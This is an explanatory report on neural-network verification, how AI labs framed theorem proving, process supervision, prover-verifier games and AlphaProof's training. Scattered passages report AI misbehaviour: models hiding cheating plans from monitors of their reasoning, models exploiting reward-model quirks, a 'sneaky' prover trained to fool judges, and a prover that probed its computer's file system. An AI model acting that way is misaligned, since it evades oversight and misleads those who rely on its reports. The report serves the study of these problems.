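| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.3 | 19.32% | 8.05% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 8/255 | 78.22% | 67.96% |
| Reduced photographs in 1,000 categories (ImageNet) | 1/255 | none | 93.87% |

The digit results were good enough to use. On ImageNet, the team proved that the network was both right and robust for only about 6% of the images. That was still an advance, because nobody had previously proved a better result than the 0.1% that a network would get by always giving the same answer.

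Training a network to be verifiable also made it less accurate. The verifiable ImageNet network misclassified 84% of unaltered images, while the same design with ordinary training misclassified 49%. A company choosing an image classifier to sell would not have picked the verifiable one.

For the digits and small photographs, the team used three networks with 471,000, 1.2 million and 17 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The ImageNet network had 8 million parameters but many more units, about 1.8 million compared with 230,000 in the 17-million-parameter network. The team checked the smaller images with an exact solver, which ran for up to ten minutes per image. The solver was too slow for the ImageNet network, so the team calculated that network's figure from interval bounds alone.

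### How far verification had come by 2026

Neural-network verifiers have since been tested on larger networks in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the largest network in that year's contest was VGG-16, a 2014 image classifier with 138 million parameters, about eight times as many as DeepMind's largest in 2018. The tasks ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes across all 150,528 input values. The organizers were willing to set a network this large, but that doesn't show that any tool proved its harder properties.

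Networks closer in design to language models were far smaller. The contest's two vision transformers, which use the same kind of architecture as language models but classify images, had between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the people who proposed the vision transformers cut the number of layers and replaced a standard component because transformers are so hard to verify.

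Size is only part of the difficulty. A network with tens of millions of parameters may be manageable if only two or five of its inputs can vary, as with some of the contest's larger entries. Deciding exactly whether a ReLU network is robust is also NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The tighter methods also need a lot of memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin examined a digit recognizer whose weights took up about 1.5 megabytes, while the adjustable slopes of the lines enclosing its ReLUs took up about 1.5 gigabytes.

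With text, it's also unclear what range of inputs to verify. A small change in a pixel's brightness leaves a picture looking the same, but there is no equally natural small change to a sentence. The guarantee could instead cover every possible prompt, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten fragments. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that a verifier that can only query the model would in the worst case have to try them all. That argument doesn't apply to bound propagation, which uses the model's internals, but bound propagation still needs a compact description of the inputs.

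Kaulen and colleagues describe a contest task that shows how researchers work around this. A language model turns sentences, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, into lists of 30 numbers. A separate network with about 4,000 parameters then sorts the lists into two classes. The verifier proves that the small network gives the right class for every list whose numbers fall within set ranges. The proof doesn't cover the language model, and a new rewording of a question may produce a list outside those ranges.

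These tools also lack the small kernel that a proof assistant uses to check results, so users have to trust the whole verifier, a large program that works with rounded numbers. In 2025 the organizers found cases where an input broke a specification on one computer and satisfied it on another, and the second-placed tool gave five answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues set a longer-term goal of requiring tools to produce proofs of the properties they certify. Theorem-proving technology could help with that, but a checked proof that a bound is correct doesn't make the bound tighter.

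None of the 2026 entries came from a frontier lab. Nearly all came from universities, and one came from a French public research institute. But two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, a product of the frontier lab Anthropic, to build the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, in two months. Kohli and colleagues had hoped in 2019 that AI would help verification keep up with AI. Here, Claude Code sped up the programming, but the tool mostly combined kinds of analysis that the field already used.

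### What became of the team

DeepMind does not appear to have announced an end to the team. A late mention of it is in the abstract of Dvijotham's Los Alamos National Laboratory talk, *Neural Network Verification*, which seems to date from 2021. The abstract credits joint work with members of the "Robust and Verified AI team" and says that finding methods both tight and scalable remained a challenge. After that, the members' work is easier to trace through their publications than through the team's name.

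Uesato moved towards alignment research. In 2020 Uesato and Ramana Kumar, the safety researcher who had worked on a verified compiler, published a way to discourage AI agents from tampering with the feedback that trains them. A 2022 DeepMind study led by Uesato, with Kumar and Geoffrey Irving among the co-authors, compared rewarding a model for each correct step in a school mathematics problem with rewarding it for the final answer. The solutions were in ordinary language, and people judged the steps. By 2025 Uesato was at Anthropic, studying whether the reasoning that models write down reflects how they reach their answers.

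Dvijotham moved to another part of Google and continued to work on robustness guarantees. A 2022 paper Dvijotham co-wrote there obtained guarantees by adding random noise to images. This method works on larger networks, but its guarantees hold only with high probability. Dvijotham later joined the software company ServiceNow. Gowal stayed at DeepMind, and in 2023 Gowal and Kohli announced SynthID, a watermark for AI-generated images. Gowal, Huang and Kohli were also co-authors of the 2022 paper on AlphaCode, a system for solving programming problems, as was Thomas Hubert, who later became a leader of AlphaProof.

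So the verification team had personal links to the people who built AlphaProof, but Kohli, an adviser, is the only one of the seven whom Google DeepMind named among AlphaProof's leaders, advisers and key contributors. The technology also differed, so AlphaProof was not a continuation of the team's work under another department's name. The team's programs took a trained network and a range of inputs, and computed numerical bounds on the network's outputs. They did not search for proofs of mathematical statements, write Lean or use a kernel.

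### Accident or mismatch

The case gives the accident explanation some support. Kohli ran both the science program and a safety team with expertise in verification, and he remained in charge of science when the safety team was no longer publicly visible. If he had given up science instead, DeepMind might have had a safety team well suited to theorem proving. But the people who started AlphaProof came from game-playing AI, which explains its placement more directly than Kohli's two jobs do. The accident explanation would be stronger if a reorganization had broken up the verification team shortly before AlphaProof began in 2022, but no public source establishes that.

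Technical mismatch explains this case better. The team built tools other than theorem provers, it acknowledged the problem of scale in a 2019 post, and Kohli put specification first among the difficulties. Even with a prover as good as AlphaProof, the team would not have known what to prove about a language model or been able to get tighter bounds on a large one.

That is a better explanation of why the team did not build a prover than of why it disappeared. University groups kept improving verifiers for years afterwards, so the field had not reached a dead end. DeepMind may have lost interest because the methods could do little for language models, because language models had become the commercially important product, or both. Both reasons would have applied at the same time and favored the same decision, so we cannot use the team's history alone to separate the effect of technical mismatch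 from that of commercial incentives.

The mismatch explanation also leaves out the ordinary programs around a network, such as the code that limits which actions an AI agent may take. A safety team could have used theorem provers on these programs, and Kohli had trained in software verification. Specifications for such code are much easier to write than a definition of a car. In 2019, though, proofs about software still took experts years of work. The team's post presented software verification as a model to learn from, but the team's own research was on the networks.

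## Published statements: what the labs said theorem proving was for

DeepMind's verification team described its proofs about neural networks as safety work. Theorem-proving teams at OpenAI, Meta and Google mostly said they wanted to improve models' reasoning or help mathematicians, and several valued proof checkers because they could check a model's proofs during training.

| Project | Declared purpose | What its builders said about trust, software or safety |
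|---|---|---|
| Autoformalization proposal (Google, 2019–20) | Reach general reasoning by way of mathematics | Programs that come with proofs of correctness |
| GPT-f (OpenAI, 2020) | Study and improve reasoning in language models | Nothing about safety; quick checking helps search and supplies training data |
| Olympiad prover (OpenAI, 2022) | Progress in automated reasoning | Software verification, in the paper but not in the public post |
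| HyperTree Proof Search (Meta, 2022) | Less work for people who formalize mathematics | Software verification, cryptography, aerospace |
| AlphaProof announcement (2024) | Mathematical reasoning as part of general AI, with benefits for science | Avoiding hallucinated steps; nothing about safety |
| AlphaProof in *Nature* (2025) | Complex reasoning learned by trial and error | Guaranteed correctness, a "reliable AI tool" |
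| AlphaProof Nexus (2026) | Advance mathematics research | Proofs that Lean's kernel accepts |

### OpenAI and the comparison with games

Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, gave three reasons for building GPT-f. First, they thought proving theorems very probably requires general and flexible reasoning, so they expected progress there to count as progress in reasoning more broadly. Second, a computer can check a proof quickly, which suits programs that search through many possibilities. Third, automatic checking lets a lab generate new training problems, which was useful because good data on reasoning was hard to collect. They compared the task to learning Go.

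All of this concerns capability. Polu and Sutskever also found that their prover improved when they retrained it on the results of its own proof searches, and they suggested repeating this as a strategy for "continuous self improvement". Safety researchers had long regarded self-improving AI as a possible danger, but Polu and Sutskever presented it only as an opportunity. At least two people with a strong interest in safety, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, read drafts of the paper, and both soon left to co-found Anthropic. The acknowledgements thank them but don't record what they advised.

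OpenAI's post *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) said formal mathematics was attractive for its richness and its similarity to games. OpenAI hoped the work would encourage research towards the IMO Grand Challenge, a call to build an AI that wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The accompanying paper, *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han et al., 2022), argued that a strong result in mathematics would mean more than one in a game and might apply to important practical problems. The paper gave software verification as an example, in a parenthesis, and the post did not mention it.

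Readers elsewhere raised the question of safety immediately. On LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, one commenter in the thread *OpenAI solves some formal math olympiad problems* called such research "very harmful" and asked OpenAI's staff to stop. Another replied that, of all capabilities research, this was "some of the best from an alignment perspective". Despite disagreeing about its value, both commenters treated the work as capability research.

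### Szegedy's route to general AI

Christian Szegedy had more ambitious aims than OpenAI's team. In *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, a draft written at Google, Szegedy (2019) predicted that machines would surpass people in general reasoning within a decade and argued that the best way to get there was to build a superhuman mathematician first.

The argument starts from a broad definition of mathematics as anything people can specify precisely. Under this definition, working out whether a program is correct or what a physical model implies is mathematical reasoning. A system that could learn any area of mathematics could therefore probably learn any science once somebody had formalized it.

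Such a system would need a huge supply of problems. It could in principle invent its own, but nobody knows how to define an interesting theorem well enough to guide the search. Szegedy also thought a system left to develop its own concepts would produce "alien mathematics" that people could hardly decipher. The safest source was the mathematics that people had already written. Only a tiny part was in formal language, so the system would have to learn to translate the rest. Szegedy expected translation and proof to improve together, because better reasoning would let the system fill larger gaps in informal arguments, and better translation would give it more problems to reason about.

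He also saw that if a system accepts bad translations and trains on them, its translations get steadily worse. He thought direct translation was too brittle, so he proposed that the system predict a list of numbers representing roughly what the formal statement means, then explore outwards from known theorems until it proves something that matches. AlphaProof later succeeded with the direct method, using a version of Google's Gemini model to translate the problems.

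Szegedy did mention benefits for software. A successful system could turn an English description into a formal specification, a program and a proof that the program meets the specification, so people with good ideas could build "complex and safe systems" without expensive specialists. This is safety in the software engineer's sense. The draft's main promise was a reasoning engine for other AI systems to use, which a safety researcher might have found alarming. Szegedy also cited a safety organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for its work on logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, but he used it to support an idea about many AI agents betting on conjectures.

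The version that Szegedy published in 2020 was a little more cautious. It called autoformalization "a promising path" to general reasoning, where the earlier version had called it possibly "the most promising path". *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?*, an essay in a newsletter about mathematics and AI, questions whether there is a single human level for a machine to reach. That is a fair objection to the wording of the forecast, though AI systems have since proved theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove, well within the decade Szegedy predicted. A bigger gap in the argument is the condition that somebody must first formalize the science in question. Kohli was worried about the same step when he said that people can verify only what they can specify.

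*Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), by Wu, Jiang and colleagues including Szegedy, again listed software uses prominently. It named formal verification, program synthesis and artificial intelligence as the fields that would gain from automatically translating mathematics into formal language.

### Meta and Google DeepMind

Lample, Lachaux and colleagues at Meta (2022) began *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* with the problem of trusting human mathematicians' proofs. They pointed out that some proofs have become so involved that only a few specialists can check them, and that mistakes can go unnoticed for years. Computers could do the checking if mathematicians wrote formal proofs, but formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, had taken more than 20 person-years. The researchers hoped their prover would reduce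 that work.

Meta AI's public announcement, *Teaching AI advanced mathematical reasoning* (2022), went further and listed software verification, cryptography and aerospace as practical uses. Meta AI wrote that many companies, including Meta, already used formal proofs to check software. It said that the tools were the same as those for theorems, and that the main difference was whether a model trained on theorems or on software functions. If that was right, Meta could have built a software prover fairly easily. Most of the team built the LLaMA language model instead, which suggests that software verification was more a selling point for the research than a plan.

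Google DeepMind presented AlphaProof as a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a very wide range of tasks. It began its July 2024 announcement by saying that AGI with advanced mathematical reasoning could open new frontiers in science and technology. It hoped that mathematicians would use such tools to explore hypotheses and save time on tedious parts of proofs, and that Gemini would get better at mathematics and broader reasoning, but it made no claims about safety in the announcement.

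It does say that correctness matters because systems that reason in ordinary language can hallucinate plausible but wrong steps, whereas Lean can check a formal proof. In *Nature* the following year, Hubert and colleagues emphasized this more, writing that recent AI systems typically lacked the formal verification needed to guarantee correctness. The journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), also presented AlphaProof as a possible solution to the difficulty of checking a language model's reasoning.

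In 2020, Polu and Sutskever valued automatic checking mainly because it helped with search and training. By 2025, AlphaProof's developers also presented it as a reason to trust the output. Hallucination had become a common complaint about chatbots, so labs had good commercial reasons to talk about reliability. But the errors they discussed were false steps in a proof, and none of these statements suggested that Lean could protect people from a system with unintended goals.

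AlphaProof's leaders seem to have emphasized similar things in public. Hubert, Mehta and Sartran discussed their motives in a 2024 episode of the technology podcast No Priors, *AI and the Future of Math, with DeepMind's AlphaProof Team*. The episode's outline includes segments on why anyone should solve mathematics, on knowledge for its own sake versus practical applications, and on verifying correctness in reinforcement learning. None of the headings mentions safety, though headings are a poor guide to what the three said in each segment.

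Hubert also gave a lecture for a Berkeley online course in spring 2025. Douglas (2025), in *Talk on AlphaProof*, told fellow Lean users that much of it was survey and storytelling and that the methods started about 50 minutes in. Notes by ayush111111, in *Alphaproof*, list the benefits of formal mathematics covered in the lecture: it removes worries about correctness and lets collaborators build on each other's proofs without rechecking them by hand. The notes also mention the "Zero" philosophy, the idea behind AlphaZero that an agent can master an environment from scratch. That idea gives the research program its own reason to use a proof checker, and it fits the game-playing background of AlphaProof's leaders.

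AlphaProof Nexus, the 2026 successor to AlphaProof, was meant to advance mathematics research, according to its paper's title. The precautions in this kind of work can still look like safety engineering. *h1* (2026), a paper on a rival prover, explains that an AlphaProof Nexus agent can edit only marked regions of a Lean file. Some regions hold the proof, and others hold values the agent must determine, such as whether a conjecture is true. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) tested both AlphaProof and Nexus on unsolved problems, and accepted a proof only if the Lean kernel accepted it and it used no forbidden axioms.

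*h1* also reports that its model tried to use Lean to explore the computer's file system, behaviour that a safety team might have written a paper about. The researchers told the model that it was working in isolation, to discourage such attempts and avoid wasting computing budget.

Labs write announcements to interest mathematicians, customers and future staff, and paper introductions to persuade reviewers that the problem matters. The omission of safety therefore doesn't prove that nobody considered it. These statements also don't include the judgment that the strategy explanation predicts, but an announcement of a new prover would be an odd place for it. They fit the incentives explanation better, because the builders so often mentioned the training signal, but they fit scientific curiosity about reasoning equally well.

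### When checking steps was alignment research

OpenAI did present some of its mathematics research as alignment research, meaning work on getting AI systems to do what people intend. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Hunter Lightman and colleagues, compared two ways of training a reward model, which is a model that scores another model's answers. The training could be based on judging final answers (outcome supervision) or on judging every step (process supervision), a comparison Uesato had already made at DeepMind in 2022. Outcome supervision can give full marks to a solution containing two mistakes that cancel out.

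People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions that a model had written in ordinary mathematical English. The researchers trained the process reward model to estimate the probability that each step was correct, then multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. A single doubtful step can therefore give a solution a low score. For example, three steps with probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2 would give a score of about 0.17.

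For each of 500 competition problems, a model wrote 1,860 solutions and a reward model chose one. The process-supervised reward model chose a solution with the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the outcome-supervised one and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. Because the two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that varied only the type of supervision. They used the large process reward model in place of human labellers and sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem. Process supervision did better at every amount of data.

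Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision, which gives a model feedback on each step of its reasoning, was good for alignment because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, while rewarding outcomes may reinforce bad reasoning that happens to work. Safety methods often make a model less useful, a loss known as the alignment tax. In their experiments the method they considered safer also performed better, so they called the tax negative, but they cautioned that the result might not hold outside mathematics.

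Meta's prover had used a very similar formula a year earlier. It estimated the chance of proving each remaining subgoal and multiplied the estimates to decide where to search next. A goal with one proved subgoal and another estimated at 0.1 scored 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. A bad estimate only wasted time, because Lean's kernel would reject an invalid proof, whereas OpenAI had no such check when its reward model overrated a false step.

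A second OpenAI project studied whether people could follow a model's reasoning. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that training a model only to get the right answer could make its solutions harder to check. In their tests on school mathematics, people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when they judged solutions from a heavily optimized model.

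Their remedy was a game with repeated rounds. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A larger "helpful" prover earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover earns them for incorrect solutions that fool it. The verifier then trains on the new solutions. During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though only the small model had served as the verifier in training.

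However, people got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. Kirchner and colleagues thought the method might help align superhuman models, because it trains a strong system to explain itself to a weaker judge. But the method also produced a model that was better at deceiving people, so its value depends on whether developers can tell which kind of prover they have.

### Process supervision after 2023

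OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, two months before the paper on prover–verifier games appeared. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Sutskever and co-authored both papers, had already left for Anthropic. Process supervision spread widely, but other researchers mostly used it to improve models' reasoning.

Researchers first dropped human labels. Google's *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), whose title describes its purpose, judges a step by having a model complete the solution many times from that point and counting how often the answer is right. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses no step labels. It rewards a model only for correctly predicting whether a whole solution is right, and the model also gets better at judging individual steps. *BioPRM* (2026) applies step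 checking to the instructions for biology experiments and notes that newer benchmarks have exposed the limits of learned step checkers.

The main limitation is that a model can learn to exploit its judge. According to *VeriGate* (2026), models trained directly on a process reward model's scores can earn high scores by exploiting quirks in the scoring, without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the same criticism and replaces the learned judge with programmed checks on each step. It also reports that researchers have begun to train step checkers with formal verification tools instead of human labels, so process supervision now uses some of the technology behind theorem provers.

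In 2025, safety researchers at OpenAI, including Lightman's co-author Bowen Baker, reported a different problem. When they penalized a model for writing down plans to cheat, it could learn to hide the plans and keep cheating. They advised labs to be careful about training directly on a model's written reasoning. The finding weakened the alignment case for process supervision, which had depended on shaping that reasoning.

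### Why Lean was different

Alignment researchers had a good technical reason to treat ordinary language separately from formal proof. They wanted to know how people could supervise a system more capable than themselves on tasks with no exact test, such as giving legal advice or planning research. School mathematics was convenient for practising this because the researchers knew the answers and could measure how well a judge did without seeing them. In Lean, the kernel determines whether a proof is valid, which leaves little to learn about human judgment. A formal proof can also be valid but unreadable, and Kirchner and colleagues wanted reasoning that people could follow.

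This reason is stronger for prover–verifier games than for process supervision. Lightman and colleagues claimed it was safer to reward sound reasoning than lucky answers, and in mathematics a proof assistant separates the two more reliably than any learned judge. Polu and Sutskever could have made the same claim for GPT-f in 2020 but didn't.

Some of the same people worked on both problems, so a split in staff doesn't explain the difference. Sutskever co-wrote both the GPT-f paper and *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Harri Edwards and Yuri Burda, whom Polu and Sutskever thanked for inspiring many of GPT-f's ideas, co-wrote both of the later alignment papers. One change was that Leike, who ran alignment research at OpenAI from 2021, was now among the authors. When researchers at Google worked on process supervision without him, they described it as a way to improve mathematical reasoning. So the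 label seems to have depended partly on which team was involved, not only on the technique.

Szegedy's account of formal reasoning changed too. In the TWIML AI podcast *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025), recorded when he was chief scientist of the start-up Morph Labs, he presented it as a robust path to AI safety, arguing that informal reasoning is open to error and subversion. He still expected formal reasoning to supply training data for models that surpass human scientists. His views may well have changed, since he had by then co-written the proposal for guaranteed safe AI. But he was also speaking for a company that worked on formal reasoning, at a time when more people wanted to hear about safety.

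## How AlphaProof learned from a proof checker, and what that offered a lab

Labs most often cited the training signal as their reason for using proof assistants. AlphaProof is the best-documented example, because Hubert and colleagues published almost the whole procedure. AlphaProof borrowed its learning algorithm from AlphaZero, which learned from who won each game. A theorem prover has no opponent, so AlphaProof learned from whether Lean accepted its proofs.

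### Learning to suggest a step

AlphaProof uses a neural network with 3 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. The network takes the current state of a proof as input, meaning the available assumptions and the remaining goals. It suggests tactics to try next and estimates how many more steps the proof needs.

Google DeepMind first trained the network to predict text in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, which it went through roughly 50 times. The researchers left out all Lean code so that the network could not memorize formal proofs of the problems they later tested it on. They then fine-tuned the network on about 300,000 examples from Mathlib, the main library of human-written Lean mathematics. Each example paired a proof state with the tactic a person had used there. Fine-tuning took only about 10 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for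 a day).

At this point the network could imitate people's proofs. To find new ones, AlphaProof combined it with a tree search. The search starts from the theorem, gets six tactics from the network and runs each in Lean, which rejects any that fail. Each of the others leads to a new proof state. To decide which tactic to follow from a state, the search gives each one a score, shown here in slightly simplified form:

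```
score = 0.99^(estimated steps left − 1)
        + c · p · √(visits to all tactics) / (visits to this tactic + 1)
```

The first term is larger when the proof looks nearly finished, at 0.96 with five steps left and 0.61 with fifty. The second term favours tactics the search has seldom tried, so that it doesn't keep pursuing one bad idea. The number c sets how much the search explores, and p comes from the probability the network gave the tactic. The formula flattens these probabilities so much that a 1% tactic and a 50% tactic get almost the same p (0.98 and 1.00). The network therefore guides the search mainly through the tactics it suggests and its estimate of the steps left.

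Some tactics split a goal into parts that all need proofs, and the search then favours the part that looks hardest. Each tactic carries a one-point penalty, but only the longest branch of a split counts. If one part takes three steps and another takes seven, the penalty is seven points, not ten. This encourages AlphaProof to split problems into parts of similar difficulty.

Some of the resulting proofs are very short. One 2020 olympiad problem is to prove that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)·aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ is less than 1 for any four positive numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d that add up to 1. AlphaProof used two tactics. The first introduced a standard inequality about weighted averages. The second passed the rest to a Lean tool that proves inequalities automatically, with hints about cubes such as (a − b)³.

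### Eighty million problems

A prover needs many different statements to practise on, whereas AlphaZero can start every game from the same position. Few such statements existed in Lean, so the team fine-tuned a version of Gemini to translate problems from ordinary language. Experts began by translating about 2,500 problems by hand. To improve the translator, a version of AlphaProof that used little compute then tried to prove that the machine's translation of a problem was equivalent to the expert's. When it succeeded, the team added the example to the translator's training data, which eventually grew to about 70,000 examples.

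The translator turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, because the team kept several versions of each problem and repeated the process as the translator improved. Many of the statements were mistranslated. In a test on 50 olympiad problems, the translator got 60% right with one attempt per problem, with 81% right in algebra but only 33% in combinatorics. These errors mattered little for training, because AlphaProof could also learn by proving or disproving the mistranslated statements.

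During the main training stage, a program called the matchmaker handed out statements and chose at random whether AlphaProof should try to prove or disprove each one. It gave priority to new statements and those that AlphaProof solved only some of the time. When a search succeeded, the network trained on the states and tactics in the finished proof. The researchers discarded failed searches. One training example in ten still came from Mathlib. As the network learned from its own proofs, the searches could solve harder problems.

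This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days. Producing the translations took about 100,000 more. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that training on this scale is probably beyond most academic groups. The training did greatly reduce the computation needed for later searches. The fully trained system solved about 30% of past olympiad problems with only 300 rounds of search each, a rate earlier versions could not match even with vastly more rounds.

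### Training on one hard problem

When search alone failed, the team could train AlphaProof further on the problem itself, a method called test-time reinforcement learning. Gemini wrote variants of the problem, such as simpler cases, generalizations and possible intermediate steps. It then wrote more variants based on the most promising ones, over as many as 15 rounds. This produced hundreds of thousands of Lean statements related to a single problem. A copy of AlphaProof then trained on these statements and the original problem until it found a proof or used up its allotted compute.

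The table shows the share of problems AlphaProof solved on three benchmarks. The first, MiniF2F, consists mostly of high-school competition problems. The second has 258 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, excluding geometry, and the third has 189 from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

| Average computing per problem | miniF2F | Past olympiads | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
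| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time training, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time training, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Test-time training added about 15 percentage points on the two harder benchmarks, but it used a thousand times as much compute as the 12-hour search. The table doesn't show how well plain search would have done with the same compute. With the most compute, AlphaProof solved 76% of the olympiad problems in number theory and 73% in algebra, but only 20% in combinatorics. It was far ahead of its competitors on the Putnam problems, where DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a strong open model from 2025, had solved about 5%.

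At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Lean experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. One combinatorics problem was so awkward to state in Lean that their attempts failed on the first day. In a side experiment, the automatic translator correctly translated the three problems that AlphaProof went on to solve.

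Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. For each of these, Gemini suggested 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each one. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to the first problem and 98% for the second, but only 7% for the sixth, the hardest in the competition. Each of AlphaProof's three successful proofs then took two to three days of test-time training, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaGeometry 2 solved its problem 19 seconds after receiving a formal version.

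### What an exact check is worth

A proof checker lets a prover improve even when most of its attempts fail. Suppose, as a simplification, that a prover has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one proof in 300 attempts is then 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Lean identifies the correct proof, the network trains on it, and later attempts become more likely to succeed.

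Now replace Lean with a grader that accepts every correct proof but also wrongly accepts 2% of failures. Of the 300 attempts, about 3 are correct and 297 are not. The grader accepts the 3 correct proofs and about 6 false ones, so two-thirds of the new training material is wrong. If p is the prover's success rate and f is the share of failures that the grader accepts, then:

```
share of accepted proofs that are correct = p / (p + (1 − p)·f)
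```

With f at 2%, this share is 98% when the prover succeeds half the time, 34% when it succeeds 1% of the time, and 5% when it succeeds once in a thousand attempts. So a grader that works well on easy problems is nearly useless on the hardest ones, where a lab most needs new proofs. In practice, f may also rise during training, because a model that trains on accepted mistakes can learn which mistakes the grader misses.

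Lean's reward gives no credit for a nearly complete proof. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 300 attempts find a proof only 3% of the time, and the network gets almost nothing to learn from. Much of AlphaProof's design deals with this problem. Mathlib gave the network a starting point, the matchmaker favoured statements the network had a reasonable chance of proving, and test-time training added easier problems related to a hard one.

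### Gold medals without Lean

In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points at the olympiad, enough for gold, with models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Luong and Lockhart explain that Google DeepMind's model, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, worked directly from the official problems and finished within the contestants' time limit. It did not need people to translate the problems or days of extra training on each one.

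OpenAI's model also worked under exam conditions, without tools or internet access. Team leader Alexander Wei, quoted by Willison in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, credited advances in general-purpose reinforcement learning and using more computing power while the model answers. Wei's colleague Jerry Tworek said the model had received "very little IMO-specific work", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025).

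The problems and the underlying models had both changed since 2024, so the scores don't cleanly compare the two methods. But a lab that mainly wanted better reasoning had good reason to prefer ordinary language, because it could use the same model for other work. Two months after the olympiad, a version of Deep Think reached gold-medal level at the world finals of a university programming contest. Lin and Cheng (2025) write in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that this result built directly on the olympiad one.

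In Wieser's discussion thread *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), a Lean user asked whether AlphaProof's approach was lacking compared with a general model, and whether Google DeepMind had tried it on the 2025 problems. The thread contains no reply from the company.

The formal work may still have helped the 2025 model. Luong and Lockhart say that its training could draw on more theorem-proving data, but they don't say whether any of it was in Lean. Several AlphaProof developers also worked on the model. The earlier calculation suggests that training without Lean requires either a grader that accepts very few false proofs or a model that already succeeds often enough that the grader's mistakes do little damage.

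### Does training on formal proofs carry over?

Polu and Sutskever had hoped in 2020 that progress in formal proof would count as progress in general reasoning. The measurements available by 2026 mostly concern the reverse, whether reasoning in ordinary language helps models write Lean proofs, and it has begun to help only fairly recently. *FormalMATH* (2025) gave models a written solution to each problem before they attempted it in Lean. This worked no better than letting them reason for themselves, apparently because the written solutions left out parameters and special cases that Lean's tactics require.

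A year later, the results had changed. *MathCoPilot* (2026) tested three general models on 21 problems each. When the models wrote an ordinary proof first, they succeeded in Lean on 20 of the 63 attempts, compared with 10 without this step. *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also found that ordinary proofs helped. Its system solved 75.6% of PutnamBench, a set of 672 Putnam problems in Lean, without ordinary proofs and 88.8% with them. However, the system also had four attempts per problem for the higher score, instead of one.

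The most direct test of whether Lean improves other reasoning had a discouraging result. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) compares PRoSFI, a method for training language models on logic problems, with requiring a complete Lean proof after each piece of written reasoning. The model that had to write Lean earned its reward only 14% of the time on one set of problems and 4% on another. The few proofs that Lean accepted were mostly single calls to an automatic tool and had little to do with the model's written reasoning. Its answers were less accurate, and its reasoning less sound, than those of a model rewarded only for correct final answers. Because the model rarely earned its reward, we can infer little from this result about a model that has mastered Lean.

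Skill in one formal language may not carry over well to another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models in a formal language simple enough to describe in a few pages. The models planned their proofs well but had serious trouble writing them in the exact syntax. The paper suggests that many of the errors came from failing to apply a skill to a closely related task.

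Specialist provers have shown a small advantage over general models in checking software. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon Web Services and Case Western Reserve University, collects earlier results on two benchmarks. On VERINA, a set of 189 introductory programming tasks, general models proved between 11% and 20% and specialist provers between 16% and 24%. On NTP4VC, a set of 600 logical conditions drawn from industrial software, general models proved at most 1.7% and specialist provers at most 3%.

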